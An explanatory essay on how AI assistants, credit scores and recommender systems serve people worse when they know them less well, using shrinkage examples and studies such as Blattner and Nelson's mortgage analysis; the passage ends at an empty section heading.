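# Unequal knowledge of people's interests as a source of unequal service by AI

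## Why equal weights give unequal service when people are known unequally well

AI systems that serve many people, such as chat assistants, recommender systems and credit-scoring models, have to estimate what would be good for each person. These estimates are better for some people than for others, because people differ in how much evidence they leave and how well a system can interpret it. A system can therefore give everyone's interests equal weight and still serve some people much worse. This can happen even if nobody involved is prejudiced and the system makes no arithmetic errors.

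Suppose two people, A and B, use the same assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model. A has talked to it most days for months and has corrected many of its answers. B signed up yesterday and has sent one message. The company behind the assistant wants a benefit to B to count exactly as much as the same benefit to A. Even if it does, the assistant still has far more information about A.

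A person's *interests* are what would actually serve that person. People's requests and past behavior are imperfect evidence of their interests. A *signal* is one piece of that evidence, such as a message, a click, a rating or an answer to a question. *Equal weights* is the rule that counts a unit of benefit or loss the same whoever receives it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write the general form of such a rule as an average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. They point out that giving everyone a weight of 1 is itself a choice about how benefits should fall. On their account, anyone who trains a model for average accuracy has already made that choice, and correct predictions are the scarce good that some people get and others don't.

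### A separate choice for each person

Suppose one number describes what a person needs from the assistant, such as how much detail its answers should include, with higher numbers meaning more detail. People's ideal settings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two thirds of people lie between −1 and +1. The assistant observes only signals, each equal to the person's ideal setting plus random noise with variance 4. Noise that is large relative to the differences between people seems about right for a chat message, since someone who is late for a train wants a short answer whatever they like on other days. The person's loss is the squared distance between the setting the assistant picks and the ideal one.

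With no signals, the best pick is 0 and the expected loss is 1. The population distribution contributes a precision (the inverse of variance) of 1, and each signal adds 1/4. After n signals, the *posterior variance*, meaning the system's remaining uncertainty about the person's interests, is therefore 1/(1 + n/4). Under squared loss, the best pick is the posterior mean, and its expected loss equals the posterior variance.

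If the assistant has 36 signals about A and one about B, A's expected loss is 1/10, or 0.1, and B's is 1/1.25, or 0.8. B's expected loss is eight times A's even though their interests have equal weight. Giving B more weight would not help, because the assistant picks a setting for B alone, and its best guess is the same whether B's interests count once or ten times. Only more evidence about B would help, and its returns diminish steeply. Three more signals would reduce B's expected loss to 0.5, but reducing it to A's 0.1 would take 35. One more signal about A would reduce A's expected loss by about 0.002.

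To choose, the assistant averages a person's signals and then pulls the average toward the population mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Its strength depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's averaged signals that reflects real interests rather than noise. In this example reliability is n/(n + 4), which is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The same rule has long been used in mental testing, where it is called Kelley's equation. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, state it as reliability times the examinee's observed score, plus one minus reliability times the mean over all examinees. A signal of −2 from B therefore becomes 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0, or −0.4.

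Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, connects the equation to Francis Galton's 1889 observation that imprecise measurements produce "regression toward the mean". In Wainer's version, the estimate moves toward the mean of the examinee's group. The choice of group matters because two people who send identical signals will get different estimates if the system sorts them into groups with different averages, and the less it knows about them individually, the further apart the estimates will be. The example avoids this problem by shrinking everyone's estimate toward the same value, zero.

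The figure of 0.8 is an average over everyone in B's position, and nearly all the extra loss from being little known falls on people who are also unusual. If a person's ideal setting is θ, shrinkage with one signal leaves out four fifths of their distance from the average and lets through one fifth of the noise, so their expected loss is 0.64θ² + 0.16. Someone with perfectly average needs loses 0.16 with one signal and 0.09 with 36, so it hardly matters to them whether the assistant knows them. Someone whose ideal setting is 2 loses 2.72 with one signal and 0.13 with 36.

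Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, reach a similar conclusion about generative AI using a rather different model. Their users fall into two clusters with opposite tastes on a list of yes-or-no features, and each user randomly departs from their cluster's pattern on some features. The assistant may ask about a few features and must guess the rest. It maximizes average utility by inferring the user's cluster and filling every gap with that cluster's most likely answer. This saves most users time but skews the output toward common tastes, at the expense of users who do not share them.

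### One choice for both people

So far, A has not benefited from B being served poorly. That changes when one action has to serve them both. Suppose A and B work in the same office and the assistant writes a single weekly briefing for both, so it must choose one level of detail.

A's 36 signals average +2, and B's one signal is −2. Shrinkage turns these into estimates of +1.8 and −0.4. With equal weights, the assistant minimizes the sum of the two expected losses by choosing 0.7, halfway between the estimates. Suppose the signals are right, so A's ideal is +2 and B's is −2. A fully informed assistant would have chosen 0. At 0.7, A's actual loss is 1.3² = 1.69, and B's is 2.7² = 7.29.

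Equal weight on people's interests becomes very unequal weight on what they have expressed, solely because of the difference in reliability. In terms of the raw averages, the choice equals 0.45 times A's average plus 0.10 times B's, so a one-unit change in A's average moves the briefing four and a half times as far as the same change in B's.

Given the evidence the assistant has, 0.7 is the best choice. A single signal has noise with a standard deviation of 2, so even a person with average needs would send a reading of −2 or lower about one time in six. Ideal settings that low are rare. After the assistant sees B's one signal, the probability that B's ideal is −2 or below is only about 4 percent. The table compares 0.7 with the choice that would be best in hindsight.

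| Level of detail | A's expected loss on the evidence | B's expected loss on the evidence | Total | A's loss if the signals are right | B's loss if the signals are right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 2.01 | 3.32 | 1.69 | 7.29 | 8.98 |
| 0 | 3.34 | 0.96 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

On the evidence, a move from 0.7 to 0 would cost A 2.03 and gain B only 1.05. An assistant that counts the two equally has no reason to make it. (Maximin, the rule of choosing whichever option is best for its worst-off person, would put the briefing somewhat nearer to B and accept a higher total.)

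B might reply that the rule is unfair, and that the assistant should take both averages at face value so that each has the same influence on the briefing. B would do better that way with these particular signals, but as a general policy it would be bad for B too. Across all the pairs the assistant might meet in which it has 36 signals about one person and one about the other, shrinkage gives the better-known person an expected loss of 0.375 and the other 1.075. Splitting the difference between the raw averages gives each of them about 1.53, because a single signal is mostly noise and that noise shifts the briefing for both. This is a strong reply to B for anyone who judges rules by their average results, though it doesn't help a B whose ideal really is −2.

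In the shared case, A also benefits when the assistant knows little about B. If the assistant had 36 signals from each of them, each would expect to lose 0.55. With 36 signals from A but only one from B, A's expected loss drops to 0.375 because the briefing follows A more closely. Users the assistant knows well therefore have no selfish reason to want it to learn more about everybody else.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on squared losses or normal distributions. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives another hypothetical example, in which a model ranks 12,000 college applicants for human review and the college has 500 places. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants from a majority group. It gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little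 data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them 0.1. Both sets of predictions are accurate on average, and the two groups have almost the same share of qualified students, 990 in 10,000 and 200 in 2,000. But a ranking by probability puts the 1,000 majority applicants with a 0.9 first, so the reviewers fill all 500 places before they reach any minority applicants.

The flat 0.1 is an extreme case of shrinkage, in which every minority applicant is assigned the group's average. Rastogi and Joachims show that a Bayes-optimal procedure, which makes the best possible use of its evidence, can have the same problem. Its predictions are near 0 or 1 when the posterior distribution is sharply peaked, but a flat distribution gives middling predictions that never reach the top of a list. Better learning methods will not easily fix this if the data or the useful features are missing.

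### Unequal weights, access and capability

Someone who knew both ideals and saw only the briefing would probably accuse the assistant of favoritism. A fully informed assistant would also produce 0.7 if it gave A about twice as much weight as B (0.675 and 0.325), so the outcome alone can't show whether the assistant knew A better or cared about A more.

More evidence about B separates the two explanations. If B sends 35 further signals and the average stays at −2, an assistant with equal weights moves the briefing to 0, while one with the lopsided weights moves it only to 0.63. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and health research has had to draw it for human doctors. *Statistical discrimination in health care* (2001), a paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, considers a physician who has no discriminatory motive but has a harder time understanding symptom reports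 from minority patients. Those patients benefit less from treatment even if their illnesses are no different, an example of what economists call statistical discrimination. Balsa and McGuire (2003) show that this kind of clinical uncertainty, prejudice, and stereotypes about how minority patients behave can each produce disparities in health, and that the effect of a policy depends critically on which one is at work.

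Access is a separate matter. *Educating primary care clinicians about health disparities* lists insurance and the availability of services under access to care, separately from problems that arise between doctor and patient once they meet. With AI, the people who lack access are those who cannot afford the assistant or don't have a good enough connection to use it. A and B do not differ in access, since both are using the same product.

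In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how developers should spend a limited budget of human feedback when an AI simulator guesses everyone's remaining preferences and guesses some people's less accurately. Their mathematical objective gives each person a weight, which expresses how much the application should prioritize that person, and a separate utility, which measures how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences. A person's weight therefore doesn't determine how well the data already represent them.

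Equal weights may not correct the problem even when the assistant can gather more feedback. They seem to in the two-person example, where one more signal from B would lower the total loss by 0.133 and one more from A by 0.002, so an equal-weights assistant with a single question would ask B. But this relies on a question being equally informative whoever answers it. Ding and colleagues also prove that in a less convenient setup, every allocation that maximizes unweighted average utility can leave one group at any chosen level between 0 and 1, even when the budget was large enough to represent that group perfectly and still meet the other group's minimum. This can happen because equal weights direct feedback to the group where it improves accuracy more.

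Capability is the easiest of these to confuse with knowledge of the user, since a lack of either leads to mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats a system whose reliability varies from task to task. The user's payoff on task x is 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the variance of the system's error on that task and q is high for users who can correct errors easily. Payoff falls as variance rises, as it does for A and B, but in this model the variance depends on the task, so two people who bring the same task face the same variance. A and B can get different service on an identical request because the variance in their case depends on the person.

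*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) varied both how many of a user's choices an assistant had seen and how well it learned from them. The experiment used 624 simulated users, each with fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, stops and cost. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had wanted. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights. An ideal Bayesian assistant, which tracks the probability of every possible set of preferences, was right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, was right 37 percent of the time after one round and no more often after five, barely better than the 33 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers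 trained Gemma to imitate the Bayesian assistant's guesses, it was right 57 percent of the time after one round and 76 percent after five.

Untrained Gemma thus gave newcomers and familiar users the same poor service. Training improved service for both but opened a gap of 19 points between them. The ideal Bayesian assistant has a gap of 23 points. Gemma 2 is an old model, and newer ones may do much better without special training, but no system that starts from the same information can outperform the Bayesian assistant. A more capable model can get closer to 58 percent for a user it has seen choose once, but it can't exceed that without another source of information. It also makes better use of everything it knows about people like A.

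Ordinary fairness checks may not reveal this. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) proposes calling a model fair if its uncertainty is the same across groups. It gives an example of a neural network that passes a conventional fairness measure but is less certain about one group than another, and an example of the reverse. Equalizing outcomes is not a safe fix either. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) warns that when two groups' predicted scores follow different distributions, equal selection rates or a single cutoff for everyone can hurt the underrepresented group.

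### Where poor knowledge of a person comes from

It helps to distinguish four reasons why an AI system might know a person badly: few signals, noisy signals, misused information and withheld information.

*Few signals* describes B's situation, which can be varied by changing n. Being an established user protects only partly against this problem. Park and colleagues observe that people use generative models for so many purposes that the models constantly face "cold-start" problems, where they have little relevant data about the person they are serving. A's 36 signals about detail in work briefings may not help when A asks for help with a holiday.

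*Noisy signals* each carry less information about a person's interests. If the noise variance rises from 4 to 16, as might happen when a system reads someone's language poorly, 36 signals leave an expected loss of 0.31, compared with 0.1 for A. That person would need 144 signals to be served as well as A. Similarly, a patient may describe everything at length and still be served poorly because the physician struggles to interpret the account.

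*Misused information* is evidence that the system has but handles badly. If the assistant took B's one signal at face value, B's expected loss would be 4, compared with 0.8 under proper shrinkage and 1 if the assistant ignored the signal. Ignoring good evidence is the opposite error, and it would raise A's loss from 0.1 to 1. Misuse is the only source that can hurt a well-known user more than a stranger. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that language models without special training often fall back on crude assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, when the user's choices suggest otherwise.

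*Withheld information* is information that a person chooses not to give the system. Sometimes the reason is time, and a user may sensibly leave a preference out of a prompt when typing it would be more trouble than a slightly wrong answer. Sometimes the reason is privacy, and Park and colleagues mention a traveler who does not want to disclose the exact state of their finances. In the formula, this traveler and a newcomer have the same low n and the same high loss. Collecting more data would solve the newcomer's problem, but it would override a decision that the traveler had every right to make.

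## Credit scores for people with thin credit files

Mortgage lenders in the United States rely heavily on credit scores, which use people's borrowing records to predict whether they will default. Someone who has had few loans, or has borrowed for only a few years, has a thin credit file. A lender judging such an applicant is in much the same position as the assistant that has had one message from B. Economists worked out many of the consequences of being in this position in the 1970s, although they wrote about employers and test scores.

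### When a noisier signal harms a group

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, imagined an employer who dislikes no group and sees each applicant's race and test score. The score is an imperfect measure of qualification, so the employer adjusts it toward the average for the applicant's group. Most of the paper concerns groups that the employer believes differ in average or spread. The end of the paper adds a case in which white applicants' scores contain less error than black applicants' scores. The employer can then rate a white applicant above a black applicant with the same high score. At low scores, the black applicant can be rated higher, because a poor result on an unreliable test is weak evidence of poor ability.

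Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, asked whether a group is worse off as a whole when a test measures its members' ability less reliably. Suppose two groups have the same average ability, 100, and the test has a reliability of 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If employers pay people their predicted ability, someone with a true ability of 120 can expect to be paid 118 in the first group and 110 in the second. Someone with a true ability of 80 can expect 82 in the first group and 90 in the second. Within the second group, the losses of more able people offset the gains of less able people, so both groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore saw no economic discrimination against the second group in this case.

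This balance depends on employers caring only about average productivity and hiring people at every level of ability. An employer who dislikes risk will offer lower wages to everyone in the badly measured group because their productivity is less certain. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much of the wage gap between black and white workers, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 percent for people with the same schooling. That seemed too large to be a charge for risk. Big firms can absorb a few hiring mistakes, and less cautious employers should bid up the wages of undervalued workers.

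A noisier test harms a group more when employers hire only the applicants they predict will be most productive. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, a test measures white workers perfectly and gives no information about black workers, and a minimum wage rules out anyone whose predicted productivity is below the overall average. Half the white workers get jobs and none of the black workers do, although the two groups are equally able.

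Noise keeps people out when the cutoff is above their group's average and lets extra people in when it is below. Suppose ability has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and reliability is 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, as it was for A and B. If an employer hires everyone with a predicted ability of at least 1, it hires about 15 percent of the well-measured group and about 1 percent of the other. With the cutoff at −1, the figures are 85 and 99 percent.

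Competition for scarce places makes the first problem worse. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which the better-measured group is almost certain to take every place once there are enough candidates for each one. It also describes a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job. A noisy test hides part of any improvement, so workers in the badly measured group invest less and end up less able, even though the groups started out equal.

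### How well credit scores predict default

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this kind of noise in the US mortgage market. They linked TransUnion's 2009–2017 credit reports on 50 million anonymized consumers to property deeds, marketing data and information about lenders. They studied the VantageScore 3.0 credit score, inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income.

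Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Lenders do not reject at random, so leaving these applicants out could distort the comparison. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at how rejected applicants handled other debts. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the two years after applying. This is a fairly rough substitute. Among approved applicants, 42 percent of those who defaulted on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35 percent of those who fell behind on the mortgage had defaulted on other debts.

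Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen applicant who did not default above a randomly chosen applicant who later did. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. VantageScore's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7 percent lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, which is 9 percent lower. These percentages make the difference look small because guessing alone gives 0.5. The score puts about 14 in 100 non-minority pairs in the wrong order, and nearly 20 in 100 minority pairs.

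A score can have a low AUC without being noisy, because people whose real risks are much alike are hard to rank. So Blattner and Nelson also estimated a model of a lender who combines the credit score with other information. For this they needed to know how risky the most doubtful approved borrowers were. US regulators regularly examine banks on whether they lend in poorer neighborhoods, and shortly before an exam banks approve more loans there, to people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank's information were worthless, these borrowers would default no more often than its other borrowers, so the difference in default rates helps to show how much the bank knows.

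Among borrowers who barely qualified for a loan, an estimated 6.9 percent of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3 percent of non-minority borrowers. A lender prejudiced against minority applicants would hold them to a higher standard, so the minority borrowers who barely qualified would default less often than their non-minority counterparts. The estimates show no sign of such prejudice, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

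The model's estimated standard deviation of noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants' scores as for non-minority applicants' scores. The estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.2 between low-income and higher-income applicants. Real risk also varied much less among low-income applicants, which probably explains much of their low AUC.

### Data bias and modeling bias

A credit score could predict poorly for a group because of faults in the formula, which Blattner and Nelson call *modeling bias*, or weaknesses in the underlying records, which they call *data bias*. Modeling bias could arise because US law keeps race out of credit scoring models, so one formula has to serve groups for whom the same record might mean different things. It could also arise because minority applicants supply only a small part of the data used to build the formula. Neither kind of bias necessarily makes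 scores too low on average.

If the formula caused the gap, a better one should close it. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants. The most accurate model used XGBoost, a machine-learning method, and 219 variables from each credit file. The table shows the difference in AUC between each disadvantaged group and everyone else.

| XGBoost model | AUC gap, minority applicants | AUC gap, low-income applicants |
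|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| One model, with training data reweighted to represent groups equally | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Separate models and reweighting barely helped. The separately trained models relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that the same facts predict default in each group. Better technology is still worth having. In the same test, VantageScore had an AUC of 0.829 for non-minority applicants and 0.774 for minority applicants, while the XGBoost model reached 0.840 for minority applicants, higher than VantageScore's for either group. But the XGBoost model also improved predictions for non-minority applicants, and most of the gap remained.

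Differences in credit files explained much more of the gap in predictive power. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by how thick their files were, whether they had defaulted before and whether they had a mortgage. They estimated, in what they acknowledge is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that differences in how the groups were spread across these categories accounted for 46 percent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

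Thin files are only part of the problem, at least for minority applicants. Thin files with no past default were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants, at 14 and 15 percent. But minority applicants were much more likely to have thin files that showed a serious default (24 percent against 11) and much less likely to have thick, clean files that included a mortgage (11 percent against 25). A serious default lowers a person's score and also makes it less accurate at predicting their future behavior, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.82 for applicants with clean files.

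The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict. One possible reason is that disadvantaged borrowers use lenders who do not report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, short-term, high-cost loans), but these did not narrow the gap. Records of rent or bank cash flow might do better, because they can cover people who have never borrowed. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, so a job loss is more likely to push a reliable payer into default. In that case, some of the uncertainty is about future events, which no record contains.

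### What more precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson then used their model to simulate what would happen if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants, and as precise for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. They left everyone's real risk of default unchanged. A mistaken rejection here means turning down someone whom a lender with full knowledge of that risk would have approved, and a mistaken approval means approving someone whom that lender would have turned down.

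| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap to comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Mistaken rejections, as a share of rejections | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistaken approvals, as a share of approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

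The paper's headline claim that equal precision would close about half the approval gap is true only for minority applicants. Low-income applicants gain less than one point, and mistaken rejections become a larger share of their rejections. This fits the earlier estimates, in which low-income applicants' scores were not much noisier.

Both disadvantaged groups have approval rates below half, so in this model the bar is above their average applicant. By the earlier argument, noise should keep some of their applicants out, but a rough calculation from the estimates suggests that this effect is small. If the bar stayed where it was, even perfect knowledge of every minority applicant's risk would raise their approval rate by only about one percentage point. Most of the eight-point gain comes from lenders lowering the bar.

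Uncertainty about a borrower costs lenders money, so they can lower the score they require when they know more about the borrower. Suppose a lender knows that one applicant's odds of default are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. Another applicant's odds are equally likely to be 1 to 5 or 1 to 80. On the logarithmic scale that credit scores use, the midpoint of those odds is also 1 to 20, but the second applicant's chance of default averages about 9 percent. Even a lender that is indifferent to risk should therefore require a higher score from someone it knows less well. This has the same effect as the deduction for risk that Aigner and Cain described, but it doesn't require employers or lenders to be averse to risk. How much applicants gain from more accurate scores depends on how much of the benefit lenders pass on. The model assumes perfect competition, and Blattner and Nelson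 acknowledge growing evidence that the mortgage market falls short of it.

They also tried the opposite experiment, leaving lenders with only the credit score and removing other information, such as the applicant's debt relative to income or what a loan officer learns in conversation. Mistaken rejections rose from 6.2 to 12.6 percent of rejections for low-income applicants, but only from 3.2 to 3.7 percent for higher-income applicants. The other information already makes up for some of the score's weakness, and lenders who automated their decisions using only the score would lose that information.

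These are all mistakes from the lender's point of view. A lender predicts repayment for its own benefit, and the model's profit formula includes interest, fees, costs and default losses, but not the loan's effect on the borrower. A mistaken rejection is a missed chance of profit, whether or not the mortgage would have been good for the applicant. Someone who is refused a loan because the score has become more accurate may have escaped a foreclosure, or may have missed out on a home they could just have managed to keep. Credit scoring is good evidence that unequal knowledge leads to unequal treatment, but lenders are not trying to serve applicants' interests or weigh them equally.

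### Credit score hysteresis

Refusing someone a loan can also keep their credit file thin, because they can't build a record of repaying it, and the next lender is just as uncertain. Blattner and Nelson call this *credit score hysteresis*, after earlier work by Blanchard and Summers on how unemployment can become entrenched.

Suppose two people with thin files and the same low risk of default apply for a mortgage, and noise in their scores puts one just above the lender's cutoff and the other just below it. Ten years later, the approved applicant has a long payment record from which lenders can judge risk fairly accurately, while the rejected one may still have a thin file. The lender finds out about a mistaken approval when the borrower stops paying, but it normally never finds out about a mistaken rejection. B is better off in this respect, because even a message the assistant answers badly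 gives it more information about B, as long as B keeps using the assistant.

Blattner and Nelson propose this loop as a consequence of their findings, but they did not follow refused applicants over time to measure it, so its size is unknown. If it is large, better scoring models will not be enough, and people with thin files will need more opportunities to build a record. A lender could provide some by approving applicants who look slightly too risky and seeing who repays. But it would bear the losses alone, while its competitors could see the good repayment records in credit reports.

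## Recommender systems and users with short histories

Online shops and streaming services have some evidence about almost every user, but far more about some users than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, examined Amazon records for beauty, grocery and health products. Only 15 to 21 percent of users had 10 or more recorded interactions, and fewer than 3 percent had 30 or more.

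### How collaborative filtering estimates tastes

Most recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a person will like from other people's behavior. It starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and nearly all the cells are empty. Even in MovieLens 1M, a fairly dense research dataset of film ratings, about 95 percent of the cells are empty.

The simplest methods compare columns. If largely the same people liked two films, the system treats the films as similar and recommends one to people who liked the other. *Matrix factorization* instead gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. One of a film's numbers might turn out to reflect how violent it is, and the matching number for a user would then reflect how much that person likes violent films. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each pair of matching numbers, sums the results,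 and adds the film's baseline, which is roughly its average rating. Training adjusts all the numbers until the predictions come close to the known ratings. The system can then fill in the empty cells.

If a model describes a user with 50 numbers but has only one rating from them, countless combinations of numbers fit that rating perfectly, and most would give absurd predictions for other films. Training therefore includes a penalty for large numbers, called *regularization*. When a user has few ratings, the penalty outweighs the evidence and keeps the user's numbers close to zero, so the predictions are mostly baseline.

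Suppose each user has one number, which is negative for people who prefer action films and positive for people who prefer dramas. Action films have the number −1 and dramas +1. An action hit has a baseline of 4.5 stars and a little-known drama has 3.5. A user whose taste is +1 would give the hit 3.5 and the drama 4.5. If the penalty is four times the square of the user's number, n ratings that match this taste exactly produce an estimate of n/(n + 4), the same shrinkage as in the assistant example. After one rating the estimate is 0.2, so the predictions are 4.3 for the hit and 3.7 for the drama, and the system recommends the hit. The drama's prediction doesn't exceed the hit's until the fifth rating. After 36 ratings, the predictions are 3.6 for the hit and 4.4 for the drama.

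When a user has no ratings, the system estimates zero difference between their tastes and the average, so every newcomer gets the same list. This is the extreme form of cold start. Many services record only clicks or purchases. An item's baseline then reflects how many people chose it, so recommendations favor popular items. This does little harm to people with mainstream tastes.

A short history can also hurt a user indirectly. The model uses the same numbers to describe a film for every user, and people who rate a lot have more influence on those numbers. Li and colleagues argue that active users can dominate the model. An inactive user is then in much the same position as B with the shared briefing.

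### Short histories and unusual tastes

Someone can rate a thousand films and still get poor recommendations if hardly anyone shares their tastes, because collaborative filtering relies on ratings from similar users. More ratings would soon help the drama fan in the example, but they would do little for someone whose enjoyment depends on a quality that the films' numbers don't capture. That person needs the service to attract more users who share their tastes.

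In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) argue that unequal accuracy is not always unfair, because people with few interactions or very specific tastes are not comparable to people who consume only popular items. Their measure of unfairness multiplies the difference in recommendation accuracy between each pair of users by the similarity of their histories, then averages the results over all pairs.

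This seems reasonable for specific tastes, but it hides much of the effect of short histories. Suppose a newcomer has interacted with five items, all of which also appear in a heavy user's history of 500. Nothing in the records suggests that their tastes differ, yet on the two similarity measures that Rampisela and colleagues test, both of which run from 0 to 1, the pair scores only 0.1 (cosine) and 0.01 (Jaccard). If the heavy user gets much better recommendations, the difference adds almost nothing to the measured unfairness.

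### The most active 5 percent

Li and colleagues labeled the most active 5 percent of users as advantaged and everyone else as disadvantaged. They tested four recommenders, from basic matrix factorization to neural networks, and all four gave the active users much better top-10 lists on average. The advantaged group also got better lists when it was defined as the top 5 percent by total spending, or by the price of their most expensive purchase.

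Li and colleagues re-ranked the lists to narrow the gap. The recommender produced a long list of candidates for each user, and a second program chose the final items from it. This program maximized the total predicted score while keeping the difference in average accuracy between the two groups below a set limit. In one test, the gap fell to less than a quarter of its original size, and overall accuracy rose.

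The improvement is surprising because re-ranking adds no information about anyone's tastes. If the original scores were already the best possible estimates, re-ranking could close the gap only by making the active users' lists worse. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that the method assumed access to the true relevance of each item, which a live service doesn't have when it makes a recommendation. That access may account for much of the improvement.

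Rahmani and colleagues tested the re-ranking method again with relevance estimated from the training data, using 96 combinations of eight datasets, six recommenders and two definitions of advantaged users. One definition was the most active 5 percent of users, and the other was the 20 percent with the most popular items in their histories, which mixes up having a long history with having mainstream tastes. How well re-ranking worked depended heavily on the definition and on the domain, such as films, music or shopping.

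Later work still compares group averages. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) defines fairness as equal performance for users at different activity levels, but calls this "usually impossible" in real systems and measures the difference between group averages instead.

### How individual sparse users fare

A group's average can be low because everyone in it gets slightly poor recommendations or because some people get terrible ones. *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks at users individually, comparing eight recommenders on MovieLens 1M and on Amazon data for software and video games. It calls users sparse if they rated a smaller share of the catalog than the average user. Between 67 and 70 percent of users were sparse, depending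 on the dataset.

Users with short histories got worse recommendations on average. Simple methods did especially badly for them, while the best models that use the order of a person's choices still did well. Only some of these users brought the average down, and others got recommendations comparable to those of active users. This fits the earlier calculation in which being little known mostly hurts people who are also unusual.

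The study by Kaur and colleagues is not strong evidence about people with very short histories. Its average MovieLens user had rated about 165 films, so someone with 150 ratings counted as sparse. The study also scored each user on a single held-out item, which makes the AUC the share of other items that the system ranked below that one. Sparse users were classed as "weak" if their AUC was no better than 0.5. A system that ranked items at random would put about half of all users above that line, so users who were not classed as weak could still have been served poorly. For a cost estimate, Kaur and colleagues assumed that 30 percent of all users, or a little under half of the sparse ones, were weak.

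Kaur and colleagues then gave weak users' histories to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and had it rank the candidate items. With one recommender, weak users' AUC on film ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.69. The gain is plausible because a language model has information about films that isn't in the ratings table. But the researchers had selected these users for their bad scores, so even a random ordering would have raised the average to about 0.5. They also describe giving users GPT-4's list only if it was better than the original, which a live service couldn't check in advance.

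### Adding guessed interactions

Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, tested adding artificial interactions to the histories of users who had few interactions or poor recommendations. For one such user at a time, they used a second recommender to predict which unseen items the person would like, then added these to the record as if the person had chosen them. They retrained the main recommender and checked whether accuracy improved for that person or for users overall. In the final version, they added items only for users whose additions had produced such an improvement.

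The table shows the results for MovieLens 100K (943 users) with and without the check. Accuracy is NDCG for the top ten items, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list.

| | Users | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check: users given extra items | 27 | 0.1629 | 0.2163 |
| With the check: everyone else | 916 | 0.1849 | 0.1988 |
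| Without the check: users given extra items | 372 | 0.1600 | 0.1395 |
| Without the check: everyone else | 571 | 0.2015 | 0.1752 |

The check ruled out 345 of the 372 candidates because the guessed items helped neither them nor users overall. When the researchers added guessed items for all 372 anyway, recommendations got worse for both groups. A system misuses information when it treats a guess based on existing data as a new signal about a person.

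The gains were also much smaller on MovieLens 1M, where accuracy rose from 0.0835 to 0.0879 for the selected users and from 0.1324 to 0.1325 overall. On Amazon beauty products, accuracy for the selected users nearly tripled, from 0.0084 to 0.0240. But accuracy for users overall rose from 0.0262 to 0.0645, so the selected users ended up further behind in absolute terms.

None of these tests included real newcomers. Baidya and colleagues kept only users and items with at least 10 interactions, which cut the beauty dataset from 1.21 million people to 1,340. Before the cut, the average person had fewer than two ratings.

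### When a longer history does not help

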